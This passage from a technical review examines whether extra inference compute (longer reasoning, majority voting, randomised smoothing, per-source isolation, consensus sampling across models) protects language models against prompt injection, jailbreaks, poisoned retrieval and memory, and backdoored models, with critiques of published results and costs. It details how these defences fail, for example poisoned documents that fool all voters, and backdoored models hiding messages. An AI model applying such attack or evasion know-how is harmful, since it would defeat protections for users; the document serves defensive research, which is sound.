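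An attacker can also target the length of a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and fail more often, though it worked less well on o1-preview. They suggest monitoring for unusually short reasoning, and the same monitor could flag unusually long reasoning.

### Open models with hidden reasoning

Wu and colleagues used budget forcing to run similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the budget from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens and tried three kinds of attack: an injected instruction, an attempt to extract a secret key from the developer's instructions, and a direct harmful request. The table shows approximate ASRs for two of the models, converted from the paper's figures and based only on the final answer.

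| Attack and model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction, QwQ-32B | 65% | 25% |
| Extracting a secret key, QwQ-32B | 40% | 20% |
| Harmful request, Qwen3-8B | 30% | 30% |

As in OpenAI's results, longer reasoning helped where the prompt stated a clear rule but not on harmful requests. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on injected instructions mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow other instructions in the data. More reasoning gave the model more chances to apply that rule.

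The gain took 160 times as many reasoning tokens, and one in four injected instructions still succeeded. The starting point may exaggerate the gain, because a model cut off after 100 tokens may do worse than the same model reasoning at its usual length. Developers would learn more from a comparison between the usual length and a longer one. The attacks were also fairly simple, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design any to exploit the reasoning.

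### Reasoning that the attacker can see

Wu and colleagues then counted an attack as successful if the unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack succeed more often, which they call an inverse scaling law. For one model, R1-Qwen-14B, the success rate of injected instructions rose from about 10% with 100 reasoning tokens to over 80% with 16,000.

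Their argument is that every extra token is another chance to write something forbidden. Let p be the lowest probability, at any step, that the next token is a forbidden one, given the text so far. Then in L tokens

$$P(\text{at least one forbidden token}) \geq 1-(1-p)^L$$

This is the earlier formula for repeated attacks, with tokens in place of attempts. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

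Extending a reasoning chain can't remove a forbidden token it already contains, so it can't lower the risk that the chain contains one. This part of the argument is certain for budget forcing, where a larger budget extends the same chain, but not for effort levels, because a model on a higher setting may reason differently from the first token onward.

The claim that the risk approaches 100% also assumes that p stays large enough to matter. Softmax gives every token some probability, but if p is one in a trillion, 16,000 tokens add almost no risk. The risk per token may also shrink as the reasoning continues, perhaps because the model has started ignoring the injected text. If it starts at one in 1,000 and halves every 100 tokens, the total risk never exceeds about 18%, however long the chain. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* calls the law "theoretically motivated"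 in one version of its abstract and "intuitively motivated" in the other, and the second description is better.

The measure also treats very different failures alike. A chain that repeats an injected instruction in order to reject it may count as a failure. Wu and colleagues concede that prompt injectors usually care about the final output, so forbidden content in the reasoning matters less to them. But an attacker who wants a secret key succeeds if he can read it in the reasoning, and harmful instructions are harmful wherever they appear.

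Seeing a model's reasoning may help a prompt injector work out why an attempt failed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks were stronger when the attacker could see the defending model's reasoning.

### Hidden reasoning that can still do harm

Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act before it finishes reasoning. Some models call outside software while they reason, so an injected instruction can trigger an action that the final answer never mentions. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls. For Phi-4-reason, the share of attacks that triggered an unsafe call rose from zero with 100 reasoning tokens to about 13% with 8,000. The models had no real tools and weren't trained to call them while reasoning, so the figure may not apply to commercial products.

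Parallel sampling has the same weakness, because five chains of 2,000 tokens give an attacker about as many chances to trigger a tool call as one chain of 10,000. If the calls take effect immediately, selecting a good answer afterwards can't undo them. A system that samples several chains should therefore hold back any action until the selector has chosen an answer.

Attackers sometimes extract hidden reasoning too. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people extracted reasoning at least ten times from each of two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Developers should therefore keep secrets out of the model's input where they can, rather than rely on hiding the reasoning.

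### Do robust models gain more?

Zaremba and colleagues' poor results on altered images led McDonald and colleagues to propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps more when the training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. If a model can't make sense of an altered photograph, a rule about how to treat it helps little, however long the model reasons.

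The tests of RICH used models that read both images and text. The attacker changed the pixels step by step, within a limit on how far each value could move. Of the three related models compared, LLaVA had no training on attacked images, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a great deal.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model misidentify an object's shape, colour or texture. The defender added a sentence describing the object correctly and told the model to trust the text over the image. Repeating the sentence used more computation. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed.

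| Model and pixel limit | No sentence | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 64 out of 255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE, 64 out of 255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, 64 out of 255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA, 16 out of 255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE, 16 out of 255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

At the smaller limit, no attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps. The most robust model gained most, as RICH predicts. But two-thirds of Delta2's gain came from adding the sentence once, which changes the instructions more than it increases computation. Repeating it added only about 12 steps, and the averages have standard errors of eight to ten steps. The sentence also contains the right answer, which a defender wouldn't normally know.

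McDonald and colleagues also argue that a weaker attack leaves the image closer to the training data, so less robust models should gain more from computation. FARE gained 8.4 steps at the smaller limit and 2.5 at the larger one, but the proportional gains were similar, at 45% and 37%.

A second experiment, closer to ordinary use, compared short answers with chain-of-thought answers on 200 photographs altered to fool other models. The first three models chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000, so only the gains from chain-of-thought are roughly comparable between the two groups.

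| Model | Unaltered images, accuracy without and with reasoning | Altered images, accuracy without and with reasoning | Gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% | 6.5 points |
| FARE | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% | 9.5 points |
| Delta2 | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% | 11 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% | 5 points |

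McDonald and colleagues conclude that only FARE and Delta2 benefited on altered images, but this depends on their strict significance threshold of 0.01. The gains for LLaVA and Qwen had p-values of 0.042 and 0.013, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. LLaVA's gain was only six images smaller than FARE's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen also gained more than Llama despite a lower starting accuracy, the opposite of what a simple reading of RICH would predict.

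Other parts of the table support the hypothesis. The three models without robustness training gained about five points less on altered images than on unaltered ones, while FARE and Delta2 gained equally on both. This suggests that attacks reduce the benefit of reasoning in less robust models without removing it.

The most direct test used a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, with reasoning budgets of up to thousands of tokens. Extra reasoning brought significant gains on altered images only after McDonald and colleagues had lightly trained the part of the model that processes images to resist attacks. In one example, a photograph of a weevil, the retrained model's reasoning mentioned the insect's distinctive snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer. Both versions share the same language model and reasoning method,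 so this test isolates the effect of robustness better than the comparison of LLaVA with Delta2 does.

Robustness training reduced accuracy on unaltered images, where FARE and Delta2 scored seven to eight points below LLaVA without reasoning. All of these experiments used attacks on images, so it is also unclear how far RICH extends to text. The closest parallel in text is the combination of SecInfer with Meta-SecAlign training, which gave more correct answers under an optimised attack than either did alone.

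### Reasoning settings in 2026 models

Results for newer models are less consistent. Anthropic tested its models with reasoning off and on in its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 5. The table gives the share of individual prompt injection attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding, off and on | Operating a graphical interface, off and on | Browsing, off and on |
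|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.4%, 7.0% | 6.2%, 7.1% | 17.8%, 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 0.3% | 6.0%, 2.3% | 1.0%, 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4%, 0.6% | 0.4%, 0.5% | 4.3%, 3.7% |

For Opus 4.8, reasoning more than halved the attack success rate in coding but nearly doubled it in browsing. The number of browsing scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 60 to 81 out of 129, too large a change to dismiss as chance. Anthropic doesn't explain the reversal. The two tests used different attacks, and some attacks may work better on a model that reasons, particularly if they were developed against such a model.

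The differences are small for Opus 5. In the graphical interface, every successful attempt came from a single one of the 14 scenarios, so the figures provide almost no evidence about the effect of reasoning outside that scenario.

Anthropic had already reported a reversal in February, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with extended reasoning and 14.8% without it. Anthropic wrote that reasoning had made earlier Claude models more robust, and that its other tests of Opus 4.6 didn't show the reversal. But the system card also contains exceptions among the earlier models. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a graphical interface, single attempts succeeded 41.8% of the time with extended reasoning and 19.0% without it.

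Other changes mattered more than the reasoning setting. With reasoning off, the ASR in coding fell from 17.4% for Opus 4.8 to 0.4% for Opus 5. In browsing, Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which screen the incoming data and the model's actions, cut the ASR of Opus 4.8 with reasoning from 31.5% to 0.08%.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) compares three effort levels of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra against one fixed attacker. On the AgentDyn agent tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) for a single attempt was 19.4% at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, it was 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, higher effort lowered the single-attempt ASR from 63.1% to 51.4%, but the ASR with ten attempts stayed above 90% at every level. The attacker didn't adapt to each level, so the comparison doesn't show how well an attack designed for high effort would work.

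*Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) reports a much smaller test of a 105-billion-parameter model. Injections succeeded in 4 of 23 cases with reasoning and 7 of 24 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning gave mixed protection against jailbreaks across frontier models.

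These results don't support a general rule that higher effort makes a model safer, so a developer would have to test each effort level in the product where the model will run. Companies would also help by publishing the number of reasoning tokens at each setting, because comparing results with reasoning on and off doesn't show how much computation produced a given change.

### One long chain or several shorter ones

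In 2025, Wu and colleagues described the security of parallel methods such as best-of-N as "largely unexplored" and left it to future work. The sampling comparisons described earlier don't fill this gap because they kept the reasoning short. SecInfer's prompts specified fewer than 150 words, and the tests of Saffron-1 allowed at most 32 new tokens. None of these studies compares several samples with one longer chain on the same model, attack and budget.

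A suitable test could allow 10,000 reasoning tokens per request and use them as one chain of 10,000, five of 2,000 or 25 of 400. The attacker would need to adapt to each arrangement separately, with the same resources each time. For tasks with two possible answers, the result would depend on how often a single 2,000-token chain gives the attacker's answer.

| One chain of 2,000 tokens fails | A vote of five such chains fails |
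|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |

A single 10,000-token chain would do better than the vote if its failure rate were lower than the rate in the second column. In the first row, the extra reasoning would have to remove more than two-thirds of the failures. In the last row, the single chain would do better even if its extra 8,000 tokens made no difference.

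## Making samples fail separately

A majority vote corrects only the errors that samples don't share. Suppose a poisoned page fools a model 30% of the time. If each of 21 samples had an independent 30% chance of being fooled, the vote would be wrong about 3% of the time. If the page fools either all 21 or none of them, the vote is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single sample. Raising the temperature or varying the system prompts, as SecInfer does, can't guarantee that samples fail separately, because every sample still reads the same page.

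### Three models reading the same documents

Models from different companies are trained differently, so they might make different mistakes. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TriShieldRAG* on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's input. The attacker's documents asserted false answers, such as that the Titanic sank in the Pacific. They contained no instructions, so this wasn't prompt injection in the strict sense, but every model still read the same poisoned text.

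Mohanty and colleagues gave Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 the same five documents and put their answers to a vote. The table shows the results on 100 questions as they replaced more of the documents with poisoned ones.

| Poisoned documents out of five | Attacker's answer returned | Average agreement (1 = unanimous) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
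| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

With five poisoned documents, the three models agreed more than in any other row and were almost always wrong. Agreement was nearly as high with no poison, so Mohanty and colleagues go too far in describing agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement depended on whether the documents were consistent with each other, so it couldn't be used to tell five clean documents from five poisoned ones.

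The vote was the last stage of a larger system that also screened documents and ranked them by trust. When an attacker avoided the one pattern the screening relied on, the whole system returned the attacker's answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a single undefended model. On a second set of questions, the rates were 85% and 86%. When the models disagreed, the system discarded the document it trusted least and tried again. The poisoned documents supported one another, so the system often discarded an unpoisoned one. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

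### Altering the input for each sample

A defender can instead change the input slightly for each sample to try to break the attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced this idea, randomised smoothing, for image classifiers in 2019. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If an attacker can change the pixels only slightly, the noisy copies of the attacked image closely resemble those of the original, which limits how much the attack can change the vote. Someone attacking a language model can usually add whole sentences, so that limit doesn't apply to text.

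*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to jailbreaks. It copies the user's prompt N times, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each copy, and generates a response to each. A checker labels every response as jailbroken or safe, and the system returns one with the majority label.

The main targets were attacks such as GCG that append an optimised string to a harmful request. Changing a few characters often breaks such a string. Replacing 10% of the characters in each of two copies of the prompt cut the attack success rate on the open model Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%. With eight or more copies, it fell below 1%.

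Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee, but it assumes that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of its string change. The next table applies their formula to a typical prompt from their tests, which has 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. SmoothLLM replaces 5% of the characters, or eight, in each of ten copies.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | One altered copy is safe | Vote of ten is safe |
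|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 62% |
| 8 | 1% | almost 0% |

The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption about k, and an attacker can choose an attack that violates it. An instruction in plain English survives many typing errors, so a model can still understand "output only the word marigold" with one character in twenty changed. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewords the harmful request, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it did much better on GPT-3.5.

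Random changes also damage the user's request, so smoothing helps only if the alteration damages the attack more than the request. When 5% of the characters were changed in each of 20 copies of the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes alterations that keep the prompt's meaning. But an alteration that keeps all of the meaning also keeps any instruction the attacker wrote in ordinary language.

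Robey and colleagues suggest recovering the lost accuracy by answering the original prompt whenever at least one altered copy gets a safe response. As described, this would undo the defence, because a fragile attack would fail on a copy and then succeed on the original. They report that the variant was about as robust as the standard version, so their program may have differed from the description.

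### Giving each sample its own source

When the attack is in one of several documents, the defender can keep that document out of most of the samples. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this isolate-then-aggregate. Its system, RobustRAG, gives the model each retrieved page in a separate call, then combines the answers. A poisoned page therefore reaches only one call, whatever it contains.

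On multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG combines the answers by majority vote, so we can calculate the worst an attacker could do. Suppose the answers from ten unpoisoned sources split 7 to 3 in favor of the right one. An attacker who poisons one of the seven sources can change the split to 6 to 4, but the right answer still wins. Poisoning two can make it 5 to 5, so the right answer is no longer guaranteed.

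Each poisoned source can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. If v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the votes that the leader and the runner-up receive from honest sources, and the attacker controls at most t sources, the leader is certain to win when

$$v_1 - v_2 > 2t$$

Scattered errors help the defender here too. If the three wrong votes had gone to three different answers, the margin would be 6 instead of 4, and two poisoned sources could only narrow the vote to 5 to 3.

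Xiang and colleagues mostly consider an attacker who adds pages, which pushes the lowest-ranked honest pages out of the top ten. They count only the votes of the remaining honest pages and require a margin greater than t. If two new pages displace two honest pages that voted for the right answer, the remaining honest vote is 5 to 3 and the attacker can force a tie. If the displaced pages had voted for the wrong answer, the remaining honest vote is 7 to 1 and the right answer is safe.

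For short written answers, the system counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. When all ten pages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept, so one poisoned page can't introduce a keyword that none of the others produced. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages.

Each row of the table covers 100 questions, with ten pages from Google per question. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system would answer correctly whatever a single poisoned page contained.

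| Model and questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B, short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B, short answers (Natural Questions) | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, short answers (RealtimeQA) | 69% | 71% | 38% |

Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero, because one page can change the whole answer. RobustRAG's accuracy against real attacks was higher than its certified accuracy. When a page contained an injected instruction, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 72% with RobustRAG and 5% without it. Certified accuracy accounts for every possible page, whereas this test used one known attack.

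### What the guarantee requires

The calculation holds only if each source controls at most one vote. The calls can't share a conversation or a memory, and a program should count the votes, because an attacker could manipulate a judge model. The sources also need separate owners, because an attacker who gets three of his own pages into the search results controls three votes.

The number of poisoned sources can't be determined from the votes, so the limit t must be set some other way. Xiang and colleagues rely on the search engine, arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results, and they mainly test one poisoned page in ten. With five poisoned pages in ten, certified accuracy fell to zero.

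The honest votes must also be the same on every run, so Xiang and colleagues use greedy decoding. If the model samples its answers at random, a source that yields a vote for the right answer in one run may not do so in the next, and the guarantee holds only with some probability.

In deployment, the developer sees the votes that came in, but not what they would have been without an attack. If at most one source is poisoned, the developer can still conclude from a 7 to 3 result that the attack didn't change the winner, because restoring that source's honest vote would leave the winner ahead by at least 6 to 4. The winner may still be wrong, since honest sources can share an error.

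The guarantee also covers only the final answer, not any action that the model takes before the vote.

Isolation does the most harm on questions that require combining several sources. Suppose a user asks which of two firms hired more people last year, and each firm's website gives only its own figure. No call includes both figures, so every call should return "I don't know." Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones, but then every part has to be answered correctly. If each of two parts had a certified accuracy of 70%, and the two were independent, only 49% of the combined answers would be certified.

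Putting several pages in each call can improve accuracy but weakens the protection against poisoned pages. Groups of three restored the seven points of accuracy that Mistral had lost on clean pages with one version of RobustRAG. However, ten pages then make only four groups, so one poisoned page can corrupt a quarter of the votes, and certified accuracy fell. Isolation can't help with the page about growing tomatoes, because the user asked for a summary of that page alone.

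### Poisoned memory and the consistent minority

Some agents save notes from past conversations and retrieve them later, so a user can plant a false note that affects other people's answers. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) tested defences for a simulated company assistant, using 15 questions on topics such as spending limits and data retention. With a cryptographic signature on every note the agent wrote, the system could reject notes that someone had inserted directly into the database, and the success rate of these attacks fell from 93–100% to zero. The signature doesn't help if a legitimate user persuades the agent to write the false note.

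For that case, Sharma's system retrieves a pool of relevant notes and runs the model five times, each time with five notes drawn at random from the pool. It then takes a vote, and the result depends heavily on which answers it counts as the same. Suppose two runs include the false note and both answer "The limit is $50,000", while the other three don't find the answer and say so in three different ways. Exact matching splits those three votes, as it split the votes for Paris in the earlier example, so the attacker wins with a minority of the runs. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect.

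Sharma's alternative has a judge model label each response as correct, malicious or neither, and then counts the labels. The three uncertain responses then win 3 to 2. In a single run of the 15 questions, the attack succeeded on 14 (93.3%) when counting strings and on 2 (13.3%) when counting labels from the same responses.

The second figure was lucky, since counting labels gave 37.8% over 450 trials. Sharma didn't repeat the string vote at that scale. Sharma also claims that the attacker would win the string vote with a single response, but one vote would only tie with the other unique strings.

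A judge can recognise a false spending limit only if it has the correct one, which the agent was supposed to find. A real system could instead group responses by the claim they make, with "I don't know" as one of the groups. Whether to count that group is an important choice. RobustRAG leaves out "I don't know" responses, so if only the poisoned page yields an answer, RobustRAG keeps its keywords.

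Random draws limit the attacker less than isolation does, because the same note can appear in several runs. If one note in a pool of 20 is false, each run has a 25% chance of including it. The earlier formula for a vote of five then gives a 10.4% chance that at least three runs include it.

Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials with a pool of this size. The 37.8% came from a pool of 11, for which the same calculation gives 41.5%. Two false notes in a pool of 20 raise the rate to 40.2%, so the protection disappears quickly if users can write many notes.

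Sharma presents these figures as upper limits, but the proof assumes that the attacker needs three of the five votes. With three possible labels, two votes could go to the attacker's label, two to the correct label and one to the third, and the result would depend on how the program breaks ties. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%, and each question took ten model calls instead of one.

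### Consensus sampling across models

Using several models is more promising when the hidden problem is in one of the models. Someone might have trained a model to insert security holes into code, or to hide secret messages in text that looks normal. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) points out that inspecting the output can't reliably detect some of these problems. Its method instead compares how likely each model was to produce the output.

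The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer y from it, and asks every model for the probability it gives to that answer. It then accepts the answer with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities of } y}$$

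If it rejects the answer, it starts another round. After R rounds without an accepted answer, it abstains.

In an example with three models, two are safe. If all three give an ordinary answer probabilities of 10%, 9% and 8%, the algorithm accepts it 94% of the time. If the unsafe model gives a sabotaged answer a probability of 60% and the safe models give it 0.1% each, the algorithm accepts it only 0.5% of the time.

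Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. The proof works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)<sup>R</sup>, where Z is the chance that a single round produces an accepted answer.

Z depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to that answer. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same answer. In the three-model example, an overlap of 0.2 between the safe models guarantees that Z is at least 0.1. If each safe model also produces a harmful output once in a million answers, the limits are as follows.

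| Rounds (R) | Chance of harm, at most | Chance of abstaining, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 35% |
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% |

More rounds make the system more useful but also raise the upper bound on its risk. The bound on abstaining also requires a majority of the models to be safe, since otherwise the unsafe ones can force the system to abstain. Both bounds apply to a single prompt, and the risk adds up over many prompts.

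Kalai and colleagues tested the method with three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. Kalai and colleagues call this test a sanity check. It was an easy case because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

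Separately trained language models overlap much less. Two models may make the same points in different words, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, so the system would almost always abstain when asked for an essay. It works better for yes-or-no questions and short factual answers. The developer also needs each model's probability for answers that the other models wrote, which rules out services that return only text.

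Kalai and colleagues expect the method to help more against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once. Poisoned documents pose the same problem as jailbreaks. If every model reads them, otherwise safe models also give the attacker's answer a high probability, and the algorithm accepts it.

The proofs apply to any set of probability distributions, so a developer could combine consensus sampling with isolation by running one model separately on each of ten sources and treating each run as a different model. The algorithm would then rarely accept an answer that only one poisoned source made likely. Short factual answers from the same model might overlap enough that the algorithm wouldn't constantly abstain, but Kalai and colleagues tested it only on images and artificial bit strings.

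## How many samples to pay for

Every extra sample costs money, and adding more often soon stops helping. SecInfer's gains levelled off at about five samples, but Saffron-1 kept blocking more jailbreaks as its search widened to 64, so no single N suits every system. Two studies of security analysis measured how much each extra vote helped.

### One vote or three

*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on finding traces of intruders in computer logs, which record the programs run, files opened and network connections made. One log has 39,198 events, of which 52 are malicious. The main overall score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing.

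Three of the models were tested with one, three, five and seven votes. Going from one vote to three substantially improved the results of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose single answers were close to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 was already stable with one vote. Beyond three votes, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) barely changed for any of the three models.

The jump could be explained by false alarms that fall on different events in each run. Suppose each run flags 60% of the 52 malicious events and a random 1% of the harmless ones. A single run then flags about 31 malicious events and 391 harmless ones. Keeping only the events flagged by at least two of three runs leaves about 34 malicious events and 12 harmless ones. On the same assumptions, five votes would remove almost all of the remaining false alarms. In the experiment, five votes were almost no better than three, so the runs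 probably shared the remaining errors.

Once extra samples stop raising the score, the money may do more good elsewhere, such as on a different model. On this log, with voting, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 at a reported cost of $2.94, GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 at $2.51, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.53 at $0.30. GPT-4.1 matched GPT-5.2 for about an eighth of the price, although it raised far more false alarms on a harder log.

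The other study, *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), presents a guard for online organisations whose members vote on proposals and whose software automatically carries out the approved ones. A proposer can describe a payment as routine but attach code that sends him the money. The guard first simulates the code. A language model then looks for a passage in the description that justifies each action, and the guard raises an alarm if any action lacks one.

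The guard was tested on 144 past proposals. The published rates are consistent with 88 of these being misleading, and the counts below are based on that figure. F1 combines the share of misleading proposals caught and the share of alarms that were correct into a score from 0 to 1.

| Votes | Misleading proposals caught | False alarms | F1 | Cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 32 | 0.812 | $0.016 |
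| 3 | 86 | 30 | 0.843 | $0.048 |
| 5 | 86 | 31 | 0.839 | $0.080 |
| 7 | 86 | 32 | 0.835 | $0.112 |

Over the whole set, going from one vote to three cost $4.61 and caught four more proposals, or about $1.15 each. (Cai and colleagues mention two recovered proposals, but the rates they report work out to four.) Going from three votes to seven cost another $9.22 and caught no more. F1 fell slightly after three votes because of two extra false alarms, which isn't evidence that more votes do harm.

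The prompt made much more difference than the votes. When Cai and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether the code did anything hidden, F1 was 0.529, compared with 0.812 for a single pass that had to justify each action. Their published prompt also tells the model to reason five times and report the most frequent result. If a developer runs that prompt in a single call, earlier passes can influence later ones, unlike with five separate samples.

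The table covers only past proposals. In a separate test, attackers who rewrote their descriptions to deceive this guard succeeded in about 20–30% of attempts. The curve over N could look different against such attackers.

### Finding and avoiding flaws in code

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, compared voting with longer reasoning at detecting vulnerabilities in real software. They used one model, a 14-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1. Prolonging its reasoning with the word "Wait" raised accuracy by at most three percentage points, at about 2,000 tokens. After that, accuracy fell because the model rejected real vulnerabilities it had already identified. Voting among three, five or eight answers generally kept improving accuracy, except on one of three classes of flaw. The prompt-injection studies lack this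 kind of comparison, but this study did not test the model under attack.

Li and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at several effort levels. High effort used about five times as many reasoning tokens as medium but raised accuracy by less than five points.

More samples help less when a model has to write secure code. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, collected 63,684 programs written by 12 models for 899 tasks. Many programs passed every functional test but failed a security test. For 86% of these, the other samples for the same task were insecure too, so neither a vote nor a perfect selector could have picked a secure program.

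Where the samples differed, a random choice was secure 54% of the time, and SPLASH's choice was secure 74% of the time. SPLASH has a model read each program under two instructions, one to review its security and one to review its style. It then measures how much less likely the model is to reproduce the code unchanged under the security instruction than under the style instruction. In a direct comparison, SPLASH chose secure code 77% of the time, compared with 68% for a leading judge model. Changing the model that writes the code can matter more. Between 24% and 60% of working programs from open-weight models were insecure, compared with 6% from Claude Opus 5 and 8% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

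*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) applies a process reward model to the same problem. The model scores the code after each block, so the system can drop an insecure continuation early. The paper reports more secure code with no loss of functionality. None of these studies tests both voting and best-of-N on the same security task, so they can't show which is the better use of compute.

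Readers should also check how a score with a k in its name is defined. In *SOSecure* (2025), secure@k is the probability that all k samples are free of vulnerabilities, so it falls as k grows. If each sample is independently secure 80% of the time, secure@5 is 33%, but a selector that always picks a secure sample when there is one would return a secure program 99.97% of the time.

### The bill and the wait

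Running samples in parallel multiplies the total cost but adds little waiting time. Cai and colleagues report about 8.8 seconds per proposal at every N when the passes run in parallel. Seven passes in a row would take about a minute. The wait grows slightly with more parallel samples, because voting may have to wait until the slowest one finishes. If 5% of calls are unusually slow, 23% of five-sample requests include at least one slow call.

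Extra samples add fewer tokens if they can share the prompt. If the prompt has 4,000 tokens and each answer has 200, one sample takes 4,200 tokens and five take 21,000 without sharing. With a prompt cache, which works like Saffron-1's shared cache, the model processes the prompt only once, so five samples take 5,000 tokens.

Input and output tokens also have different prices. In one run logged by Sun and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 read 24,901 tokens, wrote 1,309 and cost $0.157, which is consistent with prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Output made up 5% of the tokens but 21% of the cost. The next table applies these prices to the example. One row assumes that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input.

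| Samples and cache | Cost |
|---|---|
| One | 2.5 cents |
| Five, cached input free | 4.5 cents |
| Five, cached input at a tenth of the price | 5.3 cents |
| Five, no cache | 12.5 cents |

A free cache saves 64% here, but it would save only 21% if each answer also included 2,000 tokens of reasoning, because the model has to generate the reasoning separately for each sample.

A cache helps only when prompts begin identically, since the stored results for each token depend on everything before it. Methods that vary the system prompt, as SecInfer does, lose most of the saving because the prompts differ from the start. SecInfer averages about 3.4 different prompts per five samples, so the model would process about 14,400 tokens instead of 5,000. Moving the varied part to the end would restore the saving, but it might change how well the defence works, so the developer would have to test it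 again. Reordering the data for each sample also loses the saving. Sun and colleagues shuffle the log entries to avoid position effects, and a new shuffle for every vote would make the cache useless.

### Agents

An agent that draws five samples at each of 20 steps makes 100 model calls, or 120 if a judge model picks the best sample at each step. The steps have to run one after another, so the user waits for at least 20 calls however much hardware is available.

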